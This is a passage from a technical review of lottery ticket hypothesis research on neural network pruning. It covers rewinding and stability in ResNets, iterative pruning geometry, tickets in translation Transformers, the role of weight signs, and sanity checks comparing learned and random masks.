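The two warmup rows show that the procedure can find tickets at initialization. In those rows, the IMP subnetworks came within 0.2 points of the full network, while both kinds of random subnetwork fell about three to four points short. In the other four rows, the IMP subnetworks fell more than two points short of the full network. The ResNet-50 subnetwork scored 73.7%, 2.4 points below the full network and only 0.6 above a random mask. ResNet-50's standard schedule also includes warmup, but only for 5 of 90 epochs, while the warmup used for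 ResNet-20 and VGG-16 lasted nearly half of training.

Frankle and colleagues wrote that the failed IMP subnetworks were "no more accurate" than random ones, and took this to mean that neither the mask nor the starting weights helped. This is right for ResNet-20, where the IMP subnetwork scored lowest of the three. It is roughly right for ResNet-50 and Inception-v3, although their IMP subnetworks beat a random mask by 0.6 and 0.5 points, which is more than the spread between runs.

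In VGG-16, the IMP subnetwork beat the random mask by 1.5 points. The learned mask did just as well with new weights, at 91.0%, so the advantage came from the mask rather than the original weights. That advantage isn't consistent across VGG networks. In the March experiments, a VGG-19 with 2.2% of its weights scored 90.0% with the learned mask and 90.2% with a random mask that kept the same share of weights in each layer.

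On the standard ResNets, random subnetworks did about as well as IMP subnetworks at step 0. But both fell well short of the full network, so the result shows that IMP failed to find winning tickets, not that random subnetworks were as good as winning tickets.

### Instability

To explain why a short period of training matters so much, Frankle's group asked whether the random noise in SGD changes where training ends up. Two runs that start from identical weights still get the examples in a different order and with different random alterations, such as shifts and flips.

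The March paper measured the distance between the final weights of two such runs. For the standard ResNet-20, the distance was 66.4 with an IMP mask and 66.7 with a random one. With warmup, it was 9.5 with the IMP mask and 37.4 with the random one. Winning tickets therefore seemed to appear when training reliably led to similar final weights.

Distance alone doesn't show whether two solutions differ in any way that matters, so the December paper replaced it with a test based on error. The test takes the weights at step k, trains two copies to the end with different SGD noise, and calls the results A and B. It then mixes their weights in varying proportions and measures the error of each mixture. With E for error, the instability is

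max E(αA + (1 − α)B) − ½[E(A) + E(B)], for α between 0 and 1.

If A and B have errors of 8% and 9% and the worst mixture has an error of 60%, the instability is 51.5 percentage points. A value near zero means that the copies lie in the same low-error region and that error barely rises along the straight line between them. This is called linear mode connectivity. Frankle and colleagues tried 30 values of α, averaged over nine combinations of initialization and data order, and counted a network as stable if its instability was below 2%.

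At initialization, only the small MNIST network passed. For every other full network they tested, the error of the mixtures rose to the level of random guessing. All became stable early in training, and the IMP subnetworks usually did so sooner:

| Network | Full network stable from | IMP subnetwork stable from |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | iteration 2,000 (3% of training) | iteration 500 (0.8%) |
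| VGG-16 | iteration 1,000 (1.5%) | iteration 1,000 (1.6%) |
| ResNet-50 | epoch 18 (20%) | epoch 5 (5.5%) |
| Inception-v3 | epoch 28 (16%) | epoch 6 (3.5%) |

Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which could have affected the results. But giving every copy a complete training run regardless of k hardly changed the results for the full ResNet-20 and VGG-16.

The IMP subnetworks became stable and reached full accuracy at about the same rewinding points, around iteration 500 for ResNet-20 and epoch 5 for ResNet-50. At the same sparsities, subnetworks with random masks or new random weights became neither stable nor fully accurate at any rewinding point the group tried. The random-mask comparison is the most informative, because the IMP and random-mask subnetworks start with weights from the same partly trained network and differ only in which weights they keep. In the March experiments,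 random-mask subnetworks also improved as the rewinding point moved later, but they always did worse than the IMP subnetworks.

Sparsity sets limits on this result. In ResNet-20, Frankle and colleagues distinguished three ranges:

- With more than 80% of the weights left, even random masks give full accuracy.
- Between 80% and 13.4%, only IMP subnetworks do, given a suitable rewinding point.
- Below 13.4%, no subnetwork does, whatever the rewinding point.

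The corresponding boundaries for VGG-16 are 16.8% and 1.2%.

The full ResNet-50 is unstable at initialization but still trains to 76.1% accuracy, so instability cannot be harmful in itself. In ResNet-20, stability and full accuracy coincide when between 51.2% and 13.4% of the weights remain, but not in the less heavily pruned part of the middle range. Stability seems to matter when a network has too few weights to succeed without it, and later work on pruning rounds helps explain why.

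### What the first few hundred steps change

In *The Early Phase of Neural Network Training*, Frankle, Schwab and Morcos (2020) tracked a ResNet-20 through its first 4,000 training iterations on CIFAR-10. Within the first ten, gradients were very large and many weights changed sign. Weight magnitudes then grew quickly until about iteration 500. Accuracy reached 55% after 400 iterations and nearly 80% after 2,000, compared with 91.5% at the end of training. Rewinding to a point after iteration 2,000 brought essentially no further benefit.

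They then altered the early weights of IMP subnetworks to find out which of their properties mattered:

- Combining the signs from iteration 500 with the magnitudes from initialization removed the whole benefit of rewinding. The reverse combination kept part of it.
- Shuffling the weights within each layer made the subnetwork no better than one reset to step 0, at both iteration 500 and iteration 2,000.
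- Random noise with half to one times the spread of the layer's initial weights was tolerable at iteration 500, but more noise removed the benefit.

The shuffling result shows most clearly how the rewound weights differ from a random initialization. Shuffling the values within a layer makes no statistical difference before training, but it makes a large difference after 500 steps. Fresh draws from a better-chosen distribution therefore cannot replace the rewound weights, at least if that distribution treats all the weights in a layer alike.

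To test what the weights had learned from, the three researchers first trained networks on a different task, then started IMP from the resulting weights. Training on random labels for up to ten epochs did not help, and training on them for longer made the results worse. Training networks to predict how far an image had been rotated, which requires no labels, gave roughly the same benefit as early training but took about 32 times as long. The useful change in the weights therefore depends on the images and only partly on their labels. This also suggests why pretraining on other data might work as a kind of rewinding.

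Bebchuk and Shavit (2026), in *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space*, studied the same process more closely in tiny networks trained to judge whether logical formulas were true. Each formula was a list of clauses, and each clause required four variables to be true together. The signs of certain values in these networks show whether a hidden unit detects a given clause. Bebchuk and Shavit pruned half of the first layer's weights, choosing them by their estimated effect on the loss instead of their magnitude, and then examined the places where detectors would eventually form.

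| Starting point | Already within one sign of the final pattern | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random mask at initialization | 54.6% | 73.6% |
| Learned mask at initialization | 69.3% | 76.7% |
| Learned mask, rewound to epoch 10 | 78.9% | 76.9% |

The full network reached 77.1%. The learned mask gave the subnetwork a better start, and early training improved it further, which fits the idea that the first epochs move the surviving weights closer to a solution. But rewinding barely improved final accuracy, because the ticket at initialization already did nearly as well as the full network. In this respect the toy networks behave like the 2018 MNIST network, not ResNet-50. Bebchuk and Shavit limit their claims to small networks that compute logical formulas.

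### Why several rounds can beat one

If rewinding was enough for ResNet-50 at 70% sparsity, it is less obvious why pruning iteratively should allow higher sparsity. Paul and colleagues, including Frankle and Dziugaite, studied this in ResNet-20, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 using the geometry of the error landscape.

Each possible setting of the weights is a point in a space with one dimension per weight. Removing a weight fixes its coordinate at zero, so a mask confines the network to a flat slice of the space. A trained solution is surrounded by a region of other settings that have equally low error and can be reached from it in a straight line without the error rising. If the slice left by pruning still passes through this region, it contains a sparser solution that is just as good, which is why the mask is useful.

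For ResNet-50, Paul's group ran 12 rounds of 20% pruning from each of three rewinding points. With rewinding to step 0 or 1,250, the solutions from successive rounds at high sparsity didn't match the full network's accuracy and weren't connected to each other. With rewinding to step 5,000, they matched and were connected, and IMP removed about 90% of the weights without loss of accuracy. Once the subnetworks became too sparse to match the full network, successive solutions were no longer connected.

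A trained network can therefore survive only a limited cut in one round. To estimate the limit, Paul and colleagues approximated the low-error region by an ellipsoid. Its radius in direction i is rᵢ = √(2ε/λᵢ), where λᵢ is the curvature of the loss in that direction and ε is the tolerated increase in loss. Suppose that D weights remain and that pruning a fraction f of them moves the network a distance R. Rearranged, their condition for the slice to meet the region is

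f < (1/D) Σ rᵢ²/(R² + rᵢ²).

Each direction contributes a number between zero and one, and f has to be smaller than the average. A flat direction, where the region extends three times as far as R, contributes 0.9, while a steep one, where it extends a third as far as R, contributes 0.1. A large cut is difficult because it raises f and also moves the network further, which lowers the average. The loss also becomes more sharply curved as the network gets sparser, so the largest safe cut shrinks.

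The formula assumes that the slice points in a random direction. It did well at predicting the point at which removing randomly chosen weights would stop working. Magnitude pruning did slightly better than predicted, because the smallest weights tend to lie along flatter directions.

Fully retraining the network between rounds makes further pruning possible by producing new small weights to remove. Fine-tuning at a low, fixed learning rate leaves the distribution of weights much as it was after pruning, so the next round has to remove larger weights, which moves the network further. Many small steps can also reach solutions that one large step would miss. On ImageNet, each matching solution was connected to the next, but a barrier separated the first from the last.

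The same geometry explains part of the need for rewinding. Paul's group randomly perturbed the rewound weights by the same distance that the next round of pruning would move them. Wherever IMP succeeded, the perturbed subnetwork trained to the same low-error region as the unperturbed one. The rewind point has to be late enough in training that a perturbation of that size doesn't change which region the network reaches. A network with 80% of its weights left can miss that region and still reach one of many other good solutions, but a very sparse network usually can't.

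This account rests on approximations, but it has had some practical success. When the researchers used the geometry to choose how much to prune in each round, a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 reached 9% density in 7 rounds instead of 11. On ImageNet the reduction in rounds was moderate, because the amount they could safely prune was already close to 20% in the early rounds.

### Does a rewound subnetwork say anything about initialization?

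The original hypothesis was about luck in the random draw of starting weights, but rewound weights are no longer a random draw. In March 2019, Frankle and colleagues said that their ImageNet experiments gave no evidence of equally capable subnetworks at initialization, though such subnetworks might exist even if IMP could not find them.

The revised hypothesis is arguably still close in spirit to the old one, because iteration 500 is less than 1% of the way through ResNet-20's training and the sparse network does nearly all of its learning alone. This argument is weaker for ResNet-50, which has trained on every ImageNet image five times by epoch 5. It is weaker still for the ResNet-50 of Paul and colleagues, which was successfully rewound to step 5,000 of 15,970, or 31% of the way through a much shorter run.

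The result is less surprising when the rewinding point k is later. If k is T, the last step of training, a rewound subnetwork is a trained network after pruning, and researchers had known for decades that such networks can be accurate. The revised hypothesis is a substantive claim only because it requires k to be much smaller than T, though it sets no exact threshold.

Work on compression also gives reason to doubt that the early weights are special. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, tested learning rate rewinding, which restarts the learning rate schedule after each round of pruning but leaves the surviving weights at their final trained values. On three ResNets and a recurrent translation network, it did at least as well as returning the weights to an earlier state. ResNet-50 kept its full accuracy with about 17% of its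 weights, which is what remains after eight rounds that each prune 20% of the surviving weights.

Producing a small, accurate network therefore doesn't require going back to early weights. But learning rate rewinding doesn't test whether a sparse network could have trained from near the start, because the weights it starts from have already been through full training. Paul and colleagues took masks found with learning rate rewinding and applied them to the early weights. The subnetworks trained to the same error as before, so in these ResNets, finding a mask that worked with the early weights didn't require returning to them during the search. Frankle and Carbin had got better results in 2018 by resetting in every round, but they used smaller networks and reset to step 0.

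The evidence from ResNets therefore supports a narrower claim than the one made in 2018. With standard training, a sparse subnetwork that can train to full accuracy on its own exists soon after training begins, and a random mask of the same sparsity does not produce one. In these experiments, the best evidence for winning tickets at initialization comes from training with a long warmup, which lowers the full ResNet-20's accuracy by two points.

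## 2019 to 2020: Translation Transformers retested with iterative pruning and rewinding

Gale's study had failed to find winning tickets in either ResNet-50 or a translation Transformer. Rewinding worked for ResNet-50, and two groups then tried it on the Transformer. In June 2019, Yu and colleagues reported sparse Transformers that clearly outperformed random subnetworks. The following May, *Successfully Applying the Stabilized Lottery Ticket Hypothesis to the Transformer Architecture* (Brix, Bahar and Ney, 2020) compared tickets with networks pruned during training, as Gale's group had done. Rewound tickets performed about as well as those networks until sparsity became very high, but tickets reset to step 0 did worse.

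### Tickets against random subnetworks

Yu and colleagues, at Facebook AI Research, used the same English-German task as Gale's group and trained the Transformer in both of its original sizes, Base and Big. Each run lasted 50,000 updates. In every round of pruning, they removed the 20% of weights with the smallest magnitudes across the whole network and reset the others to their values at update 1,000, 2% of the way through training. This global pruning lets some layers lose a much larger share of their weights than others.

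The researchers asked whether a winning ticket performs better than a random ticket, without requiring it to match the full network. They attributed this looser standard to Frankle's group, which revised the hypothesis in 2019. They described random tickets as randomly initialized subnetworks with the same number of weights, but didn't specify whether these kept the learned mask. The comparison might therefore test only the starting weights, or both the mask and the weights.

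The unpruned Base model scored 27.6 BLEU, and its tickets outperformed random tickets. Yu and colleagues plot these results as curves and give no scores for the sparse Base models. They do give one for Transformer Big, which has 210 million weights. After five rounds of pruning removed 67% of the weights, the ticket scored 28.9 BLEU, compared with 29.2 for the full model (29.3 elsewhere in the paper). This falls just short of Frankle and Carbin's stricter standard. A gap that small could easily change between runs, and Yu and colleagues describe repeated runs only for their separate experiments on games.

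The sparse Big model has about 69 million weights, slightly more than the 60 million or so in an unpruned Base model, and scores 1.3 BLEU higher. But finding it requires training the Big model five times first.

Yu and colleagues tested iterative pruning and rewinding by dropping each in turn. Both steps improved the Base tickets, but iterative pruning helped more. In ResNet-50, rewinding had mattered more.

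The same order held for an LSTM, an older kind of language network that reads text one token at a time. A two-layer LSTM trained to predict the next word in Wikipedia articles could lose up to 90% of its weights without performing noticeably worse. The tickets did only slightly worse without rewinding, but with one-shot pruning they did worse than random tickets once 80% of the weights were gone.

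Another experiment pruned only the attention and feed-forward layers of the Base model, leaving the embeddings intact. Random tickets then lost BLEU much faster, while winning tickets declined slowly and roughly linearly. Yu and colleagues concluded that a randomly initialized subnetwork can lose many of its embedding weights but very few others. Random subnetworks can therefore look better when a study also prunes the embeddings, as Gale's did.

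### Tickets against pruning during training

Brix and colleagues, at RWTH Aachen University, trained the Base model for 500,000 steps on the same task and compared three ways of making it sparse. Plain tickets had their weights reset to step 0. Rewound tickets had theirs reset to step 25,000, or 5% of a run. Both kinds went through iterative pruning, which raised the sparsity by ten percentage points per round up to 80% and then in smaller steps. The third method was gradual magnitude pruning in a single run, with the same cubic schedule as in Gale's study. These are some of the BLEU scores, averaged over two runs:

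| Sparsity | Plain tickets | Rewound tickets | Gradual magnitude pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (full model) | 26.8 | 26.8 | 26.8 |
| 50% | 25.4 | 26.6 | 26.4 |
| 80% | 23.2 | 24.8 | 24.8 |
| 90% | 20.9 | 21.7 | 22.9 |

Plain tickets did worse than gradual pruning at every sparsity tested, from 10% to 98%. Rewound tickets did about as well as gradual pruning up to 85% sparsity and worse at higher sparsities. On English-French translation, the full model scored 39.3. Rewound tickets scored 39.2 at 50% sparsity, compared with 38.8 for gradual pruning, and 34.7 at 90%, compared with 35.6.

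Rewound tickets kept up with gradual pruning, but in a Base-sized Transformer they matched the full model only at moderate sparsity. Brix and colleagues judged that the tickets could lose up to 60% of their weights without a significant drop in BLEU, and at 60% sparsity the ticket scored 26.4. At 80% sparsity, it scored two points below the unpruned model.

Brix and colleagues also departed from the usual rewinding, which returns to weights from the first run of the full network. They took the weights at step 25,000 of the most recent sparse run, which had itself started from rewound weights, so the early training accumulated from round to round. By the fifth cut, to 50% sparsity, the starting weights had already been trained for about 125,000 steps, a quarter of a full run, so the subnetwork was far from doing nearly all of its learning alone.

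The extra training doesn't seem to explain the success at 50% sparsity, though. Brix and colleagues also pruned the full network to 50% in one step and rewound it to step 25,000 of the original run. This ticket had only 25,000 steps of earlier training, but it scored 26.4, the same as gradual pruning and one point above the plain ticket.

The accumulation probably did harm at the highest sparsities. The weights grew with every round, and some exceeded 100 in the 98% sparse model. The rewound tickets scored even lower than the plain ones at 95% sparsity (17.4 against 18.1) and 98% sparsity (11.0 against 13.3). Returning to the full network's early weights might have avoided this, so the low scores are weak evidence against rewinding itself.

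Rewinding the weights to step 12,500 or step 37,500 gave similar results, and so did learning rate rewinding, as Renda's group had found for ResNets.

Brix and colleagues got the best scores at high sparsity by combining the two approaches. They used rewinding to reach 60% sparsity and then pruned gradually to go further, which gave 25.6 BLEU at 80% and 23.5 at 90%. This method produces a better compressed model but not a lottery ticket, because the network keeps losing weights while it trains.

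### Which missing step explains Gale's result?

Yu and colleagues attributed Gale's result to the lack of iterative pruning and rewinding, but tested this only indirectly, by dropping each step from their own procedure. They didn't repeat Gale's procedure or compare their tickets with networks pruned during training, and the studies differed in several other ways:

| | Gale and colleagues | Yu and colleagues | Brix and colleagues |
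|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned Base model (BLEU) | 27.29 | 27.6 | 26.8 |
| Training steps | 500,000 | 50,000 | 500,000 |
| Source of the ticket's mask | gradual pruning in one run | iterative pruning | iterative pruning |
| Share of weights removed | same in every layer | varies by layer | same in every layer |
| Weights reset to | step 0 | update 1,000 | step 0 or 25,000 |
| Main comparison | pruning during training | random tickets | pruning during training |

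Brix and colleagues used the same model, data and training schedule for their plain and rewound tickets, so their experiments can separate several of these factors.

Iterative pruning was not enough for the plain tickets to match gradual pruning. They trailed it by 1.0 BLEU at 50% sparsity and 2.0 at 90%. Iterative pruning was also unnecessary at 50% sparsity, where the ticket pruned in a single step did as well as gradual pruning. It may matter more at higher sparsities, which could partly explain why Yu's group found it so important.

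Rewinding closed the gap up to 85% sparsity. Work on attention heads, the parallel copies of the attention operation within each layer, also suggests that a little training makes a Transformer easier to prune. *Losing Heads in the Lottery* (2020) removed up to three-quarters of the heads from Transformer Big early in training, with an average loss of 0.1 BLEU for Turkish-English translation. Removing heads before training lowered translation quality.

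Gale's masks were probably not the problem, since masks from gradual pruning can produce good tickets when the weights have had some training. Brix and colleagues took a mask that gradual pruning had produced at 60% sparsity, applied it to rewound weights, and continued with iterative pruning. The result scored 25.6 BLEU at 70% sparsity, the same as the ordinary rewound ticket, and slightly outperformed that ticket at 90%.

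The successful rewound tickets also had the same share of weights removed from every layer, so this was not the main obstacle either. Gale and colleagues had seen a sign of this in their own Transformer. Two of their other pruning methods learned how much to remove from each layer, but neither significantly outperformed magnitude pruning with equal shares, and both did worse at high sparsity.

The effect of the training setup is harder to judge. Yu's group does not state a batch size for the Transformers, but they followed the setup of *Scaling Neural Machine Translation* (Ott, Edunov and colleagues, 2018), which raised the batch from 25,000 tokens to about 400,000. With the larger batch, Ott's Big model reached a set validation loss in 13,700 updates instead of 192,000. A run of 50,000 updates therefore makes sense mainly with large batches.

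If Yu's group did use 400,000 tokens per batch, its models processed about 20 billion tokens in training. Gale's processed about 1 billion, assuming the 2,048-token batch in Gale's paper is the total for all processors. On these figures, Yu's group rewound its tickets to weights trained on 400 million tokens, or 40% of Gale's training run, so "early in training" can mean very different amounts of learning in different papers.

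Large batches might also explain why rewinding made less difference in Yu's group's experiments, because they reduce the SGD noise that makes sparse ResNets unstable at step 0. Neither translation study measured this instability, so the explanation is a guess.

Yu and colleagues were therefore half right about Gale's negative result. Rewinding removes the failure, but iterative pruning alone does not. Brix and colleagues made the same comparison with a different optimizer, Adafactor, and also found that tickets reset to step 0 perform worse than networks pruned during training, so the finding doesn't depend on Gale's exact settings.

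The two positive results rest on different baselines. Yu's tickets beat random ones, but might have done worse than gradual pruning. Brix's tickets did about as well as gradual pruning, but the study had no subnetworks with random masks, so it doesn't show how much the choice of which weights to keep contributed.

### A random baseline that keeps its trained weights

Movva and Zhao (2020), in *Dissecting Lottery Ticket Transformers*, made part of the missing comparison. They pruned Transformer Big in rounds, each time removing either the smallest 20% of the remaining weights or a random 20%, and did not prune the embeddings. After each round they restarted the learning rate schedule from its halfway point, a method called learning rate rewinding. The unpruned model scored 27.77 BLEU.

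| Weights removed, excluding embeddings | Smallest weights removed | Random weights removed |
|---|---|---|
| 36.0% | 28.00 | 27.81 |
| 59.0% | 27.93 | 27.24 |
| 79.0% | 27.61 | 26.14 |
| 86.5% | 27.16 | 25.33 |

These scores are lower than those of Yu's group partly because Movva and Zhao scored ordinary text instead of text split into tokens. The same change lowers the score of Ott and colleagues from 29.3 to 28.6.

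At 36% sparsity, random pruning did no harm, so a ticket that matched the full model there would prove little. At 79%, magnitude pruning was still within 0.2 BLEU of the full model, while random pruning had lost 1.6 BLEU. Which weights are kept clearly matters in a translation Transformer once enough are removed. Movva and Zhao call their sparse models lottery tickets but acknowledge that this stretches the term. Their randomly pruned networks also kept their trained weights, as Gale's did. A random ticket retrained from early weights would probably do worse.

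Counting the embeddings, which make up about a sixth of the model, lowers the sparsity from 79% to 66.4%. Yu's 28.9 BLEU ticket had almost the same overall sparsity, but Movva and Zhao's model had lost a larger share of its attention and feed-forward weights.

Movva and Zhao also examined where magnitude pruning had removed weights. When the whole model was 79% sparse, the decoder's attention to the encoder, which connects the translation to the source sentence, had lost only 55% of its weights. In all types of attention, the matrices that compute how strongly positions attend to each other were less sparse than those that process the values being averaged. The decoder's last feed-forward layer was up to 25% sparser than its first. A mask that removes the same share of weights from every part of the model cannot reproduce this pattern, though Brix and colleagues' results suggest that tickets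 don't need it at moderate sparsity.

### Are the signs enough?

If a sparse Transformer can learn only from weights that have already had some training, one possible reason is that this training sets their signs, meaning which weights are positive and which are negative.

The idea came from Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019), in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*. They took tickets from small networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and drew new starting weights, shuffled the old ones within each layer, or gave every weight in a layer the same magnitude. All three changes damaged the tickets when the signs were random, but did much less harm when each weight kept its original sign. With a constant magnitude and the original signs, the tickets trained as well as they did with their original weights. Zhou and colleagues suggested that a sparse network with the right signs trains well from almost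 any starting values, because the optimizer has trouble moving a weight across zero.

Brix and colleagues tried the constant-magnitude version on their Transformer. At 50% sparsity it scored 26.7 BLEU with the rewound ticket's signs and 24.6 with random signs. They tested random signs in only one experiment, at that sparsity, but the 2.1 BLEU difference is large. The ordinary rewound ticket scored 26.6 at 50% sparsity, so discarding the magnitudes did not lower the score. At other sparsities the constant version was sometimes better than the ordinary ticket (26.2 against 25.6 at 70%) and sometimes worse (24.1 against 24.8 at 80%).

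When its weights have a constant magnitude and random signs, the subnetwork keeps only the mask from the search. The score of 24.6 is therefore the study's closest equivalent to random reinitialization, and it shows that a good mask alone isn't enough.

The signs Brix and colleagues used came from the rewound weights, after tens of thousands of training steps, so it is misleading that they describe their result as showing the importance of the "initial" signs. The plain ticket kept the true initial signs and magnitudes and scored only 25.4. The two tickets have different masks, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that the network learns the useful signs during training.

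The Transformer result conflicts with the ResNet-20 experiments of Frankle and colleagues, in which the signs from iteration 500 didn't help without their magnitudes. Brix and colleagues noted the conflict but didn't explain it. Timing may explain part of it. By iteration 2,000, the signs did help in ResNet-20, although signs and magnitudes together still worked better. Only 9% of the signs changed between iterations 500 and 2,000, so fairly few changes seem to matter. Iteration 2,000 is about 3% of the way through ResNet-20's training, whereas the 50% sparse Transformer started from weights that had trained for the equivalent of a quarter of a run.

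Later work on ResNet-50 supports this explanation. Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, took a mask with 90% sparsity from AC/DC, a method that alternates between training the full network and a sparse one. AC/DC itself reached 74.68% accuracy on ImageNet. They then trained the sparse network again from different starting weights:

| Starting weights, with the learned mask | Accuracy |
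|---|---|
| Signs from epoch 10, random magnitudes | 73.97% |
| Signs from epoch 30, random magnitudes | 74.89% |
| Final signs, random magnitudes | 74.88% |
| Final magnitudes, random signs | 70.94% |
| Random signs and magnitudes | 70.6% |

Signs from epoch 30 were enough to recover the full score, and those from epoch 10 came within a point of it. The magnitudes were almost useless without the signs. Masks from two other pruning methods showed the same pattern, though for one of them the scores differed by less than two points.

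Another possible explanation is the normalization layers, which rescale a network's signals to a standard range, then multiply them by a learned scale and add a learned shift. In *Find A Winning Sign*, Oh, Baik and Lee (2025) pruned networks with learning rate rewinding, kept the mask and the signs, and drew new magnitudes. On CIFAR-100, these networks did about as well as the original sparse ones if the normalization layers were left as trained, but about as badly as networks with random signs if those layers were also reset. A scale almost always stays positive, so its sign carries little information, and resetting its magnitude discards what was learned in training.

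Oh and colleagues then changed the pruning procedure so that the signs could work without trained normalization layers. During training, they used random mixtures of the current and initial normalization values to keep the network from relying too heavily on the trained ones. With 27% of ResNet-50's weights left, a randomly initialized network given the resulting mask and signs reached 74.65% accuracy on ImageNet, against 75.26% for the full network. With the signs from ordinary learning rate rewinding, it reached 73.20%. The method also worked on MLP-Mixer, an image network with the same type of normalization as the Transformer. With 21% of its weights left, MLP-Mixer reached 59.17%, against 59.57% for the full network.

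This might help explain the success with the translation Transformer. Brix and colleagues pruned only weight matrices, and the formula for their constant depends on the number of connections entering and leaving a layer, which suits matrices but not normalization parameters. Their paper doesn't make clear whether they left the normalization layers at their rewound values, but if they did, they ran the version of the experiment that works.

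Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024), in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, give a simple case in which resetting the weights loses a necessary sign. A network with one hidden unit, f(x) = a·max(wx, 0), can learn the target function max(x, 0) only if a and w both start positive. If w starts negative, the unit responds only to negative inputs, where the target is zero, so it never learns from positive ones. If w starts positive but a starts negative, the output has the wrong sign, and training shrinks both weights to zero, where learning stops. With random signs, the network therefore fails three times out of four.

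Now suppose the unit also receives several irrelevant inputs. These sometimes activate it when x is positive even though w is negative, so if a is positive, training can push w above zero. Pruning then removes the irrelevant inputs. If w is reset to its initial value, it becomes negative again, and training the smaller network can't correct it. If training continues from the current weights, w stays positive. In this example, keeping the trained weights lowers the chance of failure from three in four to one in two.

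The same reasoning suggests why rewinding to an early point can be enough if the important signs have changed by then. In the ResNet-50 experiments of Gadhikar and colleagues, most sign changes happened within the first ten epochs. By the end of training, about half of the weights had the opposite sign from their initial one, as expected if the initial and final signs were unrelated. The signs that let these sparse networks train well therefore came mostly from early training rather than from chance at initialization.

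## 2020 to 2025: Learning rate, layer densities and the strength of random masks

If a sparse network's useful signs come mostly from early training, a ticket reset to its initial weights differs from a random subnetwork in little except its mask. Su, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Sanity-Checking Pruning Methods*, tested whether the mask gives such a ticket any advantage. In image networks trained at a standard learning rate, random masks that left a suitable number of weights in each layer did just as well. Other groups then studied how learning rate, architecture and network size affect the comparison, and whether a better search could find masks that outperform random ones.

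### Scrambled masks and random tickets

Finding and using a ticket takes two steps: choosing a mask, then training the subnetwork. Su and colleagues sabotaged only the first step, in two ways:

- They chose the mask using CIFAR-10 images with shuffled pixels and random labels, then trained the subnetwork on the real data.
- They chose the mask normally, then shuffled it within each layer, so that every layer kept the same number of weights but in random positions.

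They did this to three methods that train a subnetwork from its initial weights: the lottery ticket method with one-shot magnitude pruning, SNIP and GraSP. SNIP and GraSP choose a mask before any training. SNIP estimates how much the loss depends on each weight by multiplying the weight by its gradient, and GraSP is designed to keep the sparse network's gradients strong. On ResNet-32 and VGG-19, none of the three methods lost accuracy under either form of sabotage, so the only useful thing in their masks seemed to be the number of weights left in each layer.

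Iterative pruning didn't fix the problem with the tickets, although on VGG-19 the corrupted data did lower the accuracy of the iteratively pruned tickets somewhat. Morcos and colleagues had found that shuffling within layers was harmful at high sparsity, but Su and colleagues point out that those experiments used rewinding. Frankle's group independently reached a similar conclusion about shuffled masks at about the same time, in experiments that included ImageNet.

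If only the number of weights per layer matters, one can set those numbers by a rule and choose which weights to keep at random. Su and colleagues called the result a random ticket. They noticed that all three methods left lower densities in deeper layers, and wrote a simple formula with the same trend. In a ResNet with L layers, the density of layer l is proportional to (L − l + 1)² + (L − l + 1), with all densities scaled by the same factor to reach the desired total. For VGG networks they also divided by l², which makes the density fall faster. The last, fully connected layer always keeps 30% of its weights.

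These are accuracies for ResNet-32 on CIFAR-10, in percent. The full network reached 94.62%.

| Subnetwork | 90% sparsity | 95% | 98% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot ticket, initial weights | 92.61 | 91.37 | 88.92 |
| Iterative ticket, initial weights | 92.46 | 91.22 | 88.44 |
| Random ticket, density falling with depth | 92.97 | 91.60 | 89.10 |
| Random ticket, equal densities | 91.78 | 90.06 | 86.52 |
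| One-shot learning rate rewinding | 94.14 | 93.02 | 90.83 |
| The same, with weights shuffled within layers | 92.38 | 91.29 | 88.52 |
| Iterative learning rate rewinding | 94.86 | 94.71 | 93.43 |

Random tickets did at least as well as learned ones when both started from initial weights, but only if the layer densities were well chosen. Giving every layer the same density lowered their accuracy by about one to three percentage points, and reversing the formula, so that deeper layers kept more weights, reduced ResNet-32 to 10% accuracy, the same as random guessing. The rule isn't wholly independent of learned masks, because it was designed by looking at some. But it also worked without adjustment on ResNets with 20 and 56 layers and on two smaller VGG networks, so using it doesn't require a learned mask.

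Random tickets did worse in ResNets than the paper's subtitle, which says they "can win the jackpot", suggests. At 90% sparsity, they trailed the full ResNet-32 by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 4.9 on CIFAR-100 and 7.7 on Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes. They matched the learned tickets, but those also fell short of the full network. In VGG-19, random tickets matched the full network at 90% sparsity (93.77% against 93.70%), and VGG-16 gave similar results. Frankle and colleagues had found that random masks in VGG-16 stop matching the full network once fewer than 16.8% of the weights remain, so the sparsity that counts as nontrivial depends on the experiment as well as the network.

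### Tickets that keep some training

The last three rows of the table cover what Su and colleagues call partially trained tickets, whose weights come from later in training. They used learning rate rewinding, which keeps the final trained weights. At 90% sparsity, this method beat the random ticket by more than a point.

This advantage disappeared when they kept the learned mask but shuffled the trained weights within each layer. Accuracy fell to 92.38%, slightly below that of tickets with initial weights. Doing the first step with only half the training images also lowered accuracy, to 93.01%. Su and colleagues conclude that both the weights and the positions of the connections hold information from the data. Because the shuffle left the mask unchanged, it shows only that trained weights have to stay where they were learned. The evidence about positions comes from Frankle and colleagues,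 whose random masks did worse than learned ones on the same rewound weights.

Several rounds of pruning also helped only the partially trained tickets. At 98% sparsity, iterative pruning raised accuracy with learning rate rewinding from 90.83% to 93.43%, but lowered it for tickets with initial weights from 88.92% to 88.44%. Brix and colleagues had similarly found that iterative pruning alone did not bring plain tickets up to the level of gradual pruning in the translation Transformer.

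### Five conditions for a winning ticket

All of these experiments used a learning rate of 0.1, at which Zhuang Liu's group had already found no benefit from original weights in 2018. The tickets that Frankle and Carbin found in ResNet-20 came from lower rates. Ma, Yuan and colleagues (2021), in *Sanity Checks for Lottery Tickets*, argued that some of those successes came from undertrained full networks, which are easy to match. They repeated the ResNet-20 experiment at a learning rate of 0.005, with about 78 epochs as in the original and then with 160:

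| Training | Full network | Ticket | Same mask, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 78 epochs | 88.0% | 87.1% | 80.3% |
| 160 epochs | 89.6% | 87.4% | 82.9% |

Longer training improved the full network by 1.6 points and the ticket by only 0.3, so the gap between them grew from 0.9 to 2.2 points. At a learning rate of 0.1, the full network reached 92.3%. At that rate, the ticket had no clear advantage over the reinitialized subnetwork, and both fell below the full network as soon as pruning began.

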